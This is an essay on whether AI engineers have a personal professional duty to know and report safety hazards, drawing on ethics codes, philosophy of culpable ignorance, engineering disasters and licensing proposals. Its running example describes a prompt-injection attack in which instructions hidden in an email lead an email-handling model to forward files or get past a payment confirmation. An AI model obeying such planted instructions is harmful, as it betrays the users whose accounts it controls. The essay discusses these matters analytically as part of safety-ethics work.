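# Individual professional responsibility for AI safety: whether engineers should be expected to track safety standards and hazards

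## What a personal duty for AI safety would require

Individual professional responsibility for AI safety is the idea that AI engineers owe the public a personal duty of care, in addition to whatever their employers owe. "AI engineer" here means anyone who designs, trains, tests or deploys AI systems, including researchers at AI companies. The idea borrows from older occupations such as medicine and civil engineering, whose members are personally accountable for at least part of their work. Professional societies in computing have published codes of ethics for decades, and several already contain the duties now proposed for AI, but these codes are mostly not binding on the people who build it.

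### Four duties

The proposed responsibility is easier to judge in parts, because an engineer can meet one part and fail another. Mara, a hypothetical engineer, trains and tests a language model at an AI company. The model will read customers' email and act on it by answering messages, booking travel and paying bills.

Mara must be competent for the work. Her manager asks her to find out whether an attacker could turn the model against its users. She has trained language models for years but has never tried to attack one. To meet this requirement, she can learn how before she starts, work with someone who knows how, or tell her manager that someone else should do the job.

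She must also keep up with new hazards, standards and research that bear on her own work. A hazard is a condition of a system, or of its use, that could lead to harm. Suppose that since Mara's last project, researchers have shown that a stranger can hide an instruction in an ordinary-looking email, and that a model reading the email may follow it and forward the customer's files. An engineer who was competent a year ago but has read nothing since will not test for that. Nobody can read everything published on AI, however, and Mara's duty covers only work that bears on the email model.

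Knowing about the attack protects nobody unless Mara acts on it, so she has a duty to apply known safety measures. These are precautions that are published, usable at reasonable cost and recognised by competent people in the field. For the email model, one such measure might be requiring the customer to confirm every payment and file transfer. If Mara leaves this out because the confirmation box makes the demonstration look clumsy, she fails in this duty, however competent and well read she is.

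Finally, Mara must report hazards. Two days before launch, she finds that a reworded attack still gets past the confirmation step about one time in fifty. She cannot fix the flaw in time and has no authority to delay the launch, so she has a duty to warn someone who can act on it. It is harder to say what her duty is if that person launches anyway.

These duties require quite different things. Mara can study and read papers largely on her own, but to apply a measure she needs some control over the design, which a junior engineer may not have. Reporting may set her against her colleagues, and she may lose her job. Keeping current and applying known measures also depend on there being something definite to know, which is open to dispute in AI safety.

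### Kinds of responsibility

If the company launches and thieves use the flaw to empty a customer's bank account, Mara could be responsible in three senses. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame, whether or not anyone has the power to punish her. Professionally, she answers to the other members of her occupation, who may reprimand or expel her under rules they have written. Courts and regulators decide legal responsibility. Its most relevant form is negligence, which is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. Usually that is reasonable care, the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances.

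Often only one or two of the three apply. Mara might deserve blame for ignoring a warning she had read, yet belong to no professional body and face no lawsuit, because the customer sues the company. Professional rules can also demand more than the law does. The Institution of Civil Engineers, a professional body based in London, tells members in its code of conduct that taking all reasonable steps for safety will sometimes mean going beyond laws, regulations and the industry's best practice (ICE, 2026).

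It also matters whether Mara is responsible for a task or for an outcome. Her task is to attack the model and write up what she finds. The outcome the customer cares about is their money staying in their bank account. She can do the task well and the outcome can still be bad, because someone else chose the launch date or because nobody had thought of that particular attack. According to the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a membership society for people who work in computing, actions that accomplish assigned duties may still lead to harm, and those responsible must then undo or reduce it as far as they can (ACM, 2018). The code's introduction gives the example of an app that enlarges the type of books for people with poor sight but shows its instructions in tiny type, so it meets its technical requirement but is no use to them.

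Holding one engineer responsible for outcomes would be harsh when hundreds of people work on the same model. But if she were responsible only for her own tasks, everyone on a project could do their job properly while nobody checked whether the product was safe. Professional codes mostly take a position between these two. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, issued jointly by ACM and the IEEE Computer Society in 1999, allows an engineer to approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe. This standard applies to her conduct and the grounds for her belief, so she can meet it even if she turns out to be wrong.

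### What the existing codes require

Five codes come closest to stating what Mara would owe. ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students, but enforces it only against members. The software engineering code is also written to apply beyond members, to anyone who claims to be a software engineer or hopes to become one. The IEEE code is a promise by members, who all agree to it when they join, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) writes for engineers who hold a US state licence. According to NSPE's *Our Members*, 96% of its members are licensed engineers or engineer interns. The ICE code covers all ICE members, whatever their grade, role or country. ICE's trustees approved the current text on 24 March 2026, and ICE (2026) announced it on 17 April.

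| Code | Public safety | Keeping knowledge up to date | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Avoid harm; the public good is paramount | Treat upgrading skills as an ongoing process | From a letter of admonishment to expulsion |
| ACM/IEEE-CS | Approve only software with good grounds to think it safe | Keep learning about new developments, relevant standards and the law | None stated |
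| IEEE | Hold public safety paramount; disclose dangers promptly | Maintain and improve technical competence | Censure, loss of a senior grade, suspension or expulsion |
| NSPE | Hold public safety paramount | Keep current through practice, courses, technical literature and meetings | Discipline by the society; a licensing board may act separately |
| ICE | Have full regard for health and safety; take all reasonable steps | Develop knowledge continuously; keep abreast of emerging risks | Sanctions decided by a disciplinary board |

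The five codes hardly differ on public safety, but they differ more on keeping current. The ACM, IEEE and NSPE clauses are mainly about skill, and an engineer could satisfy IEEE's by learning a faster way to train models. The software engineering code also covers standards and law. Only the ICE code, which is for civil engineers, covers tracking the dangers themselves. ICE members should make a reasonable effort to follow new risks as they appear and keep a current list of them, which is very nearly the duty proposed for AI engineers.

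Professional codes differ in how strictly they require engineers to apply known measures. ACM members should follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. The ACM/IEEE-CS software engineering code requires following professional standards "when available", an important qualifier in a field as young as AI safety. Where appropriate standards of care do not exist, ACM says computing professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. But that clause covers systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, so it would apply to Mara's email model only if the model became that widespread. The ACM/IEEE-CS code also requires managers to make sure that engineers know the standards before holding them to those standards. NSPE's code is the strictest. If an employer insists on plans that do not conform to engineering standards, the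 engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

ACM requires computing professionals to report any sign of a risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing (disclosure by an insider to someone able to act on it) may be necessary, although ACM adds that careless reports also do harm and that people should assess the situation first. NSPE requires engineers whose judgment is overruled when life or property is in danger to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. A bank balance is property, so if Mara were under the NSPE code, her manager's refusal would not obviously end her duty.

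Unlike the others, ICE requires members to take a genuine concern to the employer or the relevant authority only where whistleblowing law, or something like it, protects them. Members without that protection still may not wilfully ignore or conceal wrongdoing. The condition is fair to the person taking the risk, but it makes the duty weakest where reporting is most dangerous.

Little in the five codes is specifically about building AI. ICE's new passages on AI require civil engineers who use AI tools in their work to understand the tools' limits, disclose how far they used them and remain accountable for the result. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* likewise deals with an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting software to produce design documents. ACM's clause fits Mara best. Under it, professionals should take extraordinary care to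 identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Read strictly, that is a demanding rule for any company that releases large models whose behaviour it cannot fully predict.

### Whom the codes do not reach

The penalties are real but light for someone like Mara. ACM must normally receive a complaint within 180 days of the alleged breach, the chair of its ethics committee may decline to pursue it, and a sanction after a full hearing needs the votes of three-quarters of the society's Council. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports that in June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to revoke a computer engineering professor's membership for repeated violations. IEEE (2022) allows five years for complaints and requires two-thirds majorities, first of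 a hearing board and then of its directors. One penalty in IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) was a five-year suspension for breaching the code's clause on harassment and bullying. In both societies the heaviest penalty is loss of membership, which does not stop an AI engineer from working. IEEE may support engineers who risk their livelihoods by following its code, but it does not promise to.

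Licensing gives a professional duty more force because engineers cannot lawfully do certain work without a licence. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *250 CMR 7.00*, the state's licensing board can fine engineers, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke their licences. Licensing boards can also enforce the duty to keep current. In November 2023, Maryland's board fined an engineer $1,500 for failing to meet its continuing-competency requirements, according to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions*. The NSPE code gets some of its force from this system. For instance, the society's Michigan branch ends the membership of anyone whose licence the state revokes (MSPE, 2017).

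No equivalent board oversees AI engineers. Even if a state counted training a model as engineering, a long-standing exemption would probably cover it. Except in civil engineering, the California Business and Professions Code exempts manufacturers, research and development companies and other industrial corporations from the engineering licence law when they work on their own products, systems or services. The exemption extends to their employees, which the statute defines to include consultants and contract staff. Mara and everyone else on the project could therefore build her email model in San Francisco without a licence.

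Engineers in other industries are often in the same position. One engineer estimated, in the American Society of Civil Engineers forum post *Unlicensed engineers working for licensure exemption organizations*, that up to 80 percent of American engineers practise in settings where ethics codes very often do not apply. The figure is rough and comes from a critic of the exemptions, but most American engineers do work without a licence. Britain has a statement of principles that also covers people outside the professional bodies. According to ICE's *Ethical principles for the engineering profession*, the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering want everyone engaged in engineering to be "educated and encouraged" to follow it, which is weaker than an obligation.

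Most people who build AI don't need a licence and don't belong to a body that could discipline them. Those who join ACM or IEEE do so voluntarily and can resign.

There are five main views of what, if anything, should bind engineers. Some people think engineers already have a moral duty to know the hazards, because people who make something dangerous owe that to those it might hurt. Supporters of licensing want AI engineering to become a profession, with a board that decides who may practise and can withdraw its approval. Others want negligence law to define the duty, so that courts decide after an accident what care the engineer should have taken. Others think responsibility belongs first to the organisation, which sets the budgets and launch dates. And some think engineers should refuse to work on dangerous projects, or leave them, even if they would do the work carefully.

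## The view that engineers owe the public a duty to know the hazards

Supporters of the moral view think Mara has a duty to her users even if no law, contract or professional body requires it. She is building a product that could hurt them, and she is far better placed than they are to find out how.

### Why the duty would fall on engineers

The argument for this duty starts with the fact that engineers can learn about hazards that the public can't easily see. A customer who watches the email model answer ten messages correctly can't tell that an eleventh, from a stranger, might make it act against their interests. Even people who are being harmed may find the harm hard to see. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which compares AI developers to trustees, discusses harms that build up gradually as someone uses an AI assistant, such as emotional dependence. Each conversation may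 look harmless to the user, but the developer can look for a pattern across many users.

Engineers can also prevent some harms with little work if they act early. Adding a confirmation step might take Mara a week while she is still designing the email model. After launch she would have to change a product that people already use, and if she waits until a theft, at least one customer has already been harmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked who is responsible for 24 kinds of risk. For nearly all of them, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and the people affected much less so. One expert reasoned that developers decide a model's design, structure and default settings. The experts rated types of actor, so the survey doesn't establish what any one employee owes, but that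 reasoning seems to apply to whoever makes the decision.

Customers also rely on Mara. They give the model access to their inboxes because they assume that somebody competent has looked for ways it could go wrong, and Mara knows they assume this. If nobody has looked, their trust makes them less safe, because they drop precautions they would otherwise take.

Finally, the engineer chose this work and could earn a living doing something else. Expecting special care from someone who volunteered for a dangerous job is less of an imposition than expecting it from a passer-by.

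These considerations are strongest together. A security blogger might know as much as Mara about instructions hidden in emails, but he owes her customers much less, because he didn't build the model and they aren't relying on him.

It would be strange if Mara had a duty to act only on the hazards she happens to know about, since she could then shrink her obligations by reading less. An engineer who had studied no published attacks would owe her users nothing, although they rely on her as much as they would on one who had studied them all. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* makes the same argument about companies, saying that a trustee cannot meet her duty of care by staying ignorant of what she could know. A developer may have good reason not to look at everything users do, such as protecting their privacy, but it is evading its duty if it designs its system so that it can't find out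 about harm.

### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known argument for a duty to inquire comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the Victorian mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford. Under the heading "The Duty of Inquiry", Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He considers having it overhauled, which would be expensive, but then reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will surely look after so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

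Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't help him, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him." He stifled his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford argues that he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely on this voyage and many later ones, because he had already done wrong by believing without checking when the ship left port.

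The reasoning of Clifford's shipowner is easy to find in technology companies. Arguing that a new model is safe because the last three caused no disaster is much like arguing that a ship is safe because it has weathered many storms, and it is equally weak if the new model can do things the old ones couldn't. But Clifford's owner is easier to blame because he had doubts and stifled them. An engineer who has never heard of a hazard has no doubts about it, so it is less obvious what she has done wrong.

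### Culpable ignorance

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses cases in which someone first fails to improve what they know, or makes it worse, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance (definition quoted in Miller 2018, *Circumstantial ignorance and mitigated blameworthiness*). Smith calls the earlier step a "benighting act". Talbert (2013) adapts one of Smith's examples, in which a doctor gives a patient the wrong treatment while believing it is the best available. Whether she is to blame for the error depends partly on whether she was to blame for the mistaken belief, for instance because she hadn't kept up with her reading.

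Suppose Mara deletes, unread, a security bulletin that describes the email attack. Two months later, still unaware of the attack, she approves the model. She was wrong to delete the bulletin. Smith distinguishes three views on whether she is also to blame for approving the model. Conservatives think culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act, moderates think it is a partial excuse, and liberals think it is a full one.

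Smith strongly doubts the conservative answer, that the earlier failure makes the later wrong blameworthy, although people often cite her for it. In 1983 she concluded that conservatives and moderates could defend their positions only by accepting moral luck, the idea that how much blame you deserve can depend on how things happen to turn out. She now thinks that even moral luck doesn't fully support them, and that no argument for either position is available. Most philosophers disagree with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they widely accept that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

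Miller proposes a view in between, that blame for the later act depends on what the person foresaw when doing the earlier one. If Mara deleted the bulletin thinking the worst outcome was an embarrassing reply to a customer, she is less to blame for an emptied bank account than if she had thought of theft and deleted it anyway.

Mara is to blame for deleting the bulletin on all of these views, so the duty to inquire holds whichever one is right. Smith's doubts make the duty more like Clifford's, in that an engineer who never looks has already done wrong, even if by luck nobody attacks the model.

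### Rosen's objection

Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, developed a more threatening argument. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't blame a person for acting in ignorance unless the ignorance was their own fault. If we apply this principle consistently, we may rarely be justified in blaming anyone.

Mara didn't test for hidden instructions because she had never heard of them, so we have to ask whether her ignorance was her fault. If she had stopped reading security papers, that was her fault only if she knew she ought to keep reading. If she honestly thought security was another team's job, we have to ask how she came to think so and whether that was her fault. The questions end only when we reach a moment of what philosophers call akrasia, when she knew what she ought to do, all things considered, and did something else. FitzPatrick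 (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, describes Rosen's 2004 version of this argument, which adds that we can never be confident such a moment occurred, so we should suspend judgment about blame.

Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that blameless ignorance excuses people even when the ignorance is moral. An engineer might know that her model will hurt people and sincerely see nothing wrong in releasing it. Rosen would excuse her if she formed that opinion innocently. Elizabeth Harman rejects this in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She argues that many people who act wrongly are blameworthy even though they think they are doing nothing wrong and have not been careless in forming their beliefs.

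One of FitzPatrick's two replies is that we often do know when people act against their better judgment, because they feel guilty while doing it. His examples are eating too much ice cream and playing internet chess when he should be working. This reply justifies blaming some people after all, but not Mara, who felt no guilt about papers she didn't know she should read.

The other reply helps more. FitzPatrick imagines a ruthless businessman called Potter who thinks his practices are perfectly acceptable. Potter is well educated and has heard plenty of criticism, which he dismisses out of arrogance and laziness. He has never knowingly neglected a duty to think harder. FitzPatrick argues that he is still to blame for his ignorance, because nothing in his abilities or circumstances made it unreasonably difficult to learn better, and his own vices stopped him. Blaming Potter does require that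 he know beliefs need critical checking. He does know this, since he would never trust a stock forecast from a single firm with an interest in the answer.

Neil Levy, another philosopher, answered that this is still unfair. Potter doesn't see his arrogance as a fault, so he sees no reason to correct it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy thinks we can't reasonably expect people to do what they see no reason to do.

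Levy may be right about Potter, but engineers are a better case for FitzPatrick because checking claims is part of their job. An engineer who would run her model herself before accepting that it is 5% faster knows to check a claim that it is safe. She probably also suspects some danger. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who knows her act might be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if she isn't to blame for her uncertainty. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows an account by Rik Peels on which ignorance fully excuses only someone who believes the opposite of the truth or has never considered the question. On that account, an engineer who has wondered whether her model is safe but hasn't pursued the question has at most a partial excuse.

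Rosen is sceptical about blame, but his argument takes for granted that people have duties to inform themselves, and he thinks these duties are stricter for some people than for others. When an expert relies on special competence to make a high-stakes decision, Rosen says, we may fault them for not knowing something even if it was extremely difficult to find out. His argument also gives a professional body a reason to put the duty in writing. If Mara has read a code that includes the duty to keep up with the hazards and she ignores it, she can no longer say she didn't know she had that duty.

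### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was the structural engineer for the Citicorp tower, a 59-storey office building that opened in Manhattan in 1977. A church stood on one corner of the site, so he raised the tower on four columns and put one under the middle of each side instead of at the corners, where most engineers would have put them. New York's building code required engineers to calculate the effect of wind blowing squarely onto a building's faces, and his design met that requirement.

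In June 1978, after a student asked him about the columns, he also calculated the effect of wind blowing diagonally onto two faces at once. It increased the stress in some of the braces by 40%, which might have been tolerable on its own. But he had recently learned that the builders had joined the braces with bolts, which were weaker than the welds he had planned, and that his own firm had approved the change without telling him. At the joints, the stress increased by 160%. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the machinery that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would hit New York about once every sixteen years.

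According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 account in *The New Yorker*, LeMessurier considered keeping quiet, but then told the architect, the insurers and Citicorp, although he expected it to ruin him. For weeks, crews welded thick steel plates over more than 200 joints at night, while office workers continued to use the building by day. In early September a hurricane headed up the coast, but it turned out to sea before reaching the city.

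Engineering teachers have often held LeMessurier up as a model because he looked for a hazard that no rule required him to check, and reported it at some risk to himself. Still, he did this after people had moved in, and largely because a student happened to ask. He had met the code, which was probably all that ordinary practice demanded, but the code was written for ordinary buildings and his was very unusual. Under Rosen's stricter rule for experts, he should have checked the diagonal winds before construction.

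The public knew almost none of this for 17 years. Citicorp told the press that the welding was a precaution and that there was no danger, and a newspaper strike soon stopped most reporters from asking more. Officials and the Red Cross drew up plans to evacuate the neighbourhood, but nobody told the people who lived and worked there that they might have to leave. In a 2002 essay, *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, the architecture professor Eugene Kremer objected to the misleading statements and to leaving the public at risk without their knowledge. He also pointed out that the silence kept a valuable lesson from other engineers.

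That last criticism matters for a duty to know the hazards, because an engineer who designed a similar tower in 1985 could have read everything in print and still not have learned about Citicorp's joints. Engineers can keep up only with what other engineers disclose, so a duty to know the hazards is much less useful unless engineers must also disclose the ones they find.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since modelled a similar building and found diagonal winds less dangerous than LeMessurier had calculated. If they are right, the repairs may not have been necessary. That wouldn't make him wrong to order them, just as a safe arrival wouldn't have cleared Clifford's shipowner, because each is responsible for what he did with the evidence he had.

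### Who makes the case for AI researchers

Academics make most of the published arguments, and they often write about "developers" without saying whether they mean a company or the people in it. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, compares AI designers to the engineers and architects responsible for aircraft and buildings. It quotes the philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, who think AI developers must consider undesirable effects even more carefully than other designers do, because they are handing decisions to a technology and often can't predict exactly what it will decide. On this view, unpredictability doesn't excuse an engineer from investigating hazards.

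Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, addresses individuals directly. He ended a lecture in October 2015 by talking about that day's careers fair, telling students that mathematicians create powerful tools and should think carefully about whose hands they put them in. He has taught a course on the subject since 2016. The course notes, published in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), devote a section to mathematicians who violate people's privacy out of ignorance, as distinct from those who do it deliberately. Chiodo also sets out steps for a project, from deciding whether to begin it to planning for emergencies.

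Some researchers ask this of their own field. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that carries out research starting from an existing paper. The report argues that people who build such systems must stay fully aware of the risks and have a responsibility to report them, including concrete failures. It lists the system's own failures and recommends against using the system to write real conference submissions. Kremer wanted similar disclosure from LeMessurier.

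Some writers on web forums go further and ask researchers to investigate their employers by regularly looking up how the company's products are used and what lawsuits it faces, and to raise questions internally about what they find. Some readers have objected that this will annoy anyone who doesn't already think the work is harmful. They have a point, but a researcher can think AI is good and still want to know whether her own model has hurt anyone.

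### Whether researchers can foresee the uses

Mara knows what her model is for, but many AI researchers work on general methods and may have no idea who will use them. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) considers at length the objection that scientists often can't predict who will use their models or for what purpose, because their knowledge is incomplete and fallible. Their training also doesn't prepare them to judge social and political questions, which many people think lie outside a scientist's role. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that leading conferences have begun asking for statements about ethical or social impact, but that researchers on theoretical projects often struggle to anticipate consequences, especially diffuse or indirect ones.

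Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much the unpredictability of AI excuses the people who build it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, would by default hold everyone who helped cause a bad outcome fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this view to people who build AI hacking tools. It finds less basis for blaming toolmakers who could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented a harm, even though they may have helped cause it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on states' legal obligations to regulate AI, argues by contrast that designers who know they can't predict what a system will do, and build it anyway despite a grave risk, should bear more responsibility for that reason.

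Engineers seem to owe the public a duty to know the hazards of their work when there is specific evidence of grave danger. If the duty applied more generally, most basic research would violate it, because hardly anyone can predict what will come of a new idea.

*Dead Zone of Accountability* asks more modestly that scientists defend the social claims they make, without requiring them to become social scientists. That demand applies to many researchers. A researcher who predicts in her paper's introduction that her method will help doctors can't easily claim that its uses are unknowable when someone asks about the harms.

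The duty also requires less foresight than the objection implies. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must have foreseen the particular harm or only that somebody might get hurt, but the duty to know the hazards is mostly a duty to learn what other people have already found. Mara doesn't have to imagine a thief who hides instructions in an email, because researchers have published the attack. The duty grows as the work gets closer to use, and it would require almost nothing of someone proving theorems about how networks learn if few published hazards bear on her work, as may be the case.

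### Whether the duty demands too much

Montminy (2016) thinks people are to blame when they fail to do what they can to act morally. Taken literally, this could make anyone with free time and internet access blameworthy for not reading more, even Mara, since there is always another paper she could have read.

Rosen's standard is less demanding. He argues that morality requires people to take the precautions we normally expect, which he calls ordinary prudence, but not to do everything possible, which he calls maximal prudence. He imagines a man called Ed who watches for signs but misses them, and walks onto private land without realising it. Ed could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but nobody expects walkers to do that. How easy the information was to find does not always matter either. If someone had slipped a map of the property lines into Ed's backpack without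 telling him, he could have learned the truth in seconds, but he would have had no reason to look.

FitzPatrick mentions a similar case in medicine. A journal supplement describes a side effect that a doctor ought to know about, but her nurse accidentally throws the supplement away. The doctor has an excuse, because she had a sensible way of keeping up and it failed through no fault of hers. Mara would have the same excuse if the company's email filter had caught the security bulletin, but not if she deleted it herself.

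So Mara has to take the steps a conscientious person in her job would take, and more when she is the expert others rely on. How much she has to read depends on her employer and on whether AI safety has definite standards to follow. If the company schedules every hour of her week for building, she can keep up only at night and on weekends, and her managers seem at least as much to blame as she is when she misses something.

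## The view that AI engineering should be a licensed profession

Nothing stops Mara's managers from filling her week with other work. Supporters of licensing argue that employers would have to leave time for safety work if only licensed engineers could lawfully build AI products and a board could take the licence away from anyone who skipped that work.

### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, made the most detailed proposal for licensing AI engineers in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2025. She blames AI's harms on bad engineering decisions, made by people who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She opens with the rush to build AI tools for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in only four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how the tools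 were trained and tested and judged none of them ready for patients, but hospitals were already using them. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell such tools if their livelihoods had depended on meeting a professional standard.

Very few AI degrees require a course in safety, security or ethics, so students can graduate without studying how AI systems hurt people. Sharma would make such courses compulsory, then require a licence to build commercial AI products. States usually license American professions, but she wants a federal licence because AI crosses state lines so easily.

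A board of practitioners and lay people would run the system and would first have to define AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but she leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model does, so Mara might need a licence for only half of her job. Sharma prefers a board's definition to one in a statute because a board can change it. Nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do, and the board could likewise create different grades of licence or open some tasks to unlicensed engineers.

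The board and the professional associations would also write practice standards. Sharma considers ACM's code and the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "threadbare" compared with doctors' standards. She would base the new standards on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, trying out draft standards in the field and inviting public criticism. An equivalent for AI might list the attacks Mara should try on a model that reads email and the records she should keep.

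Finally, professional tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, such as a claim that an engineer never checked her training data for privacy violations. They could fine her, order her to take more training, restrict the kind of work she does, or suspend or revoke her licence. Unlike expulsion from ACM, losing the licence would stop her from building AI products for a living.

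It is less clear how the licence would make engineers keep up with new hazards. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, Sharma leaves the licensing body to decide whether licences expire and whether their holders must keep studying. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, a Communications of the ACM article by the chairs of a task force that examined the question in 2001, reported that most states issued engineering licences for life and only some required continuing education. Someone who had learned nothing since 1970 could still hold a licence. Maryland now requires continuing education, and the fine its board imposed in 2023 shows that the board checks.

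But an engineer might meet a continuing-education rule, like IEEE's clause on competence, without studying any new hazard. Practice standards might do more. If the board's standards required a test for hidden instructions in emails, every licensed engineer who built an email model would have to learn about that hazard.

### Refusing an employer's order

Sharma wants to license people rather than companies or models, partly because a licence would give engineers a way to refuse. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would compromise the patients' care, because the doctor would be committing malpractice, which is negligence by a member of a recognised profession. At present, Mara can only tell her manager that launching with a known flaw is a bad idea. With a licence, she could say that approving the launch would break her profession's rules, that she might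 never work in AI again, and that the company would be liable too.

Employers would probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so they would have a financial reason not to give orders that lead to claims. An engineer who resigned would keep her licence, which could help her reassure investors if she started her own company. Sharma argues that if the government licensed companies instead, talented people would have to gather at the few large ones.

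Pete Warden (2026) writes in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* that when a software engineer refuses an executive's request today, the executive overrules her. If she quits, the executive hires someone else, and neither the executive nor the new engineer faces any consequences. Compulsory licensing would change this because her replacement would answer to the same licensing board. If licensing were voluntary, the company could hire someone without a licence.

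Even a compulsory licence would help Mara only as much as its standards allowed. If the standards forbade launching a model that handles payments while a known attack still works one time in fifty, she could end the argument by citing the rule. If they only required "thorough testing", her manager could answer that she had tested thoroughly and the decision to launch was his. He could also move her to another project and ask a less strict licensed colleague to approve the model.

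### Research labs and open-source work

Sharma wouldn't license everyone who works on AI. In her view, people who explore AI in research labs or open-source communities aren't building systems for the public, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory aren't practising medicine. She accepts that they may need some regulation, but doesn't think they need a licence.

That is reasonable for a university group. It is much less reasonable for a company that trains the most capable models, where research and product development are stages of the same work. The company may test a model and use it internally for months before selling access to it. If the model is good at breaking into computers, a thief who steals it during those months could do as much damage as any later customer. The model could also do harm inside the company if engineers give it access to their systems and it behaves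 unexpectedly. Yet if "research lab" includes the company's research division, Mara would need a licence to build an email assistant, but her colleagues could train the much more powerful model it runs on without one.

The comparison with medicine also leaves something out, since medical researchers generally need an ethics committee's approval before they try a treatment on people.

Open-source work raises a similar problem. Sharma's examples of useful rules include a ban on releasing highly capable models for anyone to download. She writes that if the profession adopted this ban, Meta could not force its engineers to break it. But the ban would bind those engineers only if they needed a licence to build a model that the company gives away. The board could deal with both problems by defining AI engineering to include training any model above a certain level of capability, whether or not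 anybody sells it. That would narrow the exemption a good deal, which I think is necessary if the licence is meant to cover the most dangerous work.

### What the professional bodies want

In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. It wants upgrades to receive the same care as the original launch, which matters when a company changes the model inside a product every few months. It also calls for continuing education in AI technology and ethics.

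In advice to NIST, NSPE's then president, Rick Guerra, asked for only one licensed or certified person on an AI project, with authority to approve or reject its methods. That would be much easier to introduce than licensing the whole team, though it would depend heavily on one person's judgment.

A model that controls a water plant plainly has a "direct impact", but other cases are harder. Mara's email model can empty a bank account, but it probably isn't what most people mean by a threat to public safety. A model that the company uses only for its own research might not qualify either, even if it is more dangerous than the other two.

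In Britain, *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), from BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, recommends starting with the public sector by making professional registration a condition of all its technology roles, including those of contractors. People in high-impact roles, such as those who build systems that decide who gets an essential service, would appear on a public register and work towards published goals for their continuing professional development. Employers could then see whether engineers were keeping their knowledge up to date, which is hard to tell from a licence issued for life.

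BCS commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults in August 2025. Of the respondents, 85% thought IT professionals should have to join a register and follow an independent code if their work affects the public, and 82% wanted chartered or registered status for people in high-impact AI roles. They agreed less about who should uphold the standards, with 50% choosing an independent professional body, 46% the government and 42% employers.

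The BCS register currently lists only members who choose to be on it. Rashik Parmar, a former BCS chief executive, suggested something stronger when he told Tech Monitor that doctors can be struck off a register and asked why AI professionals shouldn't be licensed too. But under BCS's current proposal, Mara could still work unregistered as long as her company didn't sell the email model to the government.

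### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd and killed 114 people. As with the Citicorp tower, the problem was a change to the steel connections.

The walkways hung one above the other, at the fourth and second floors. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof through both walkways and held up each one separately. Havens, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The connections on the upper walkway now had to carry the weight of both walkways, as if a climber on a rope had a second climber holding on to his legs.

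*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) found that the change essentially doubled the load on those connections. The original design had only about 60% of the capacity the city's building code required, but it would have held the people on the walkways that evening.

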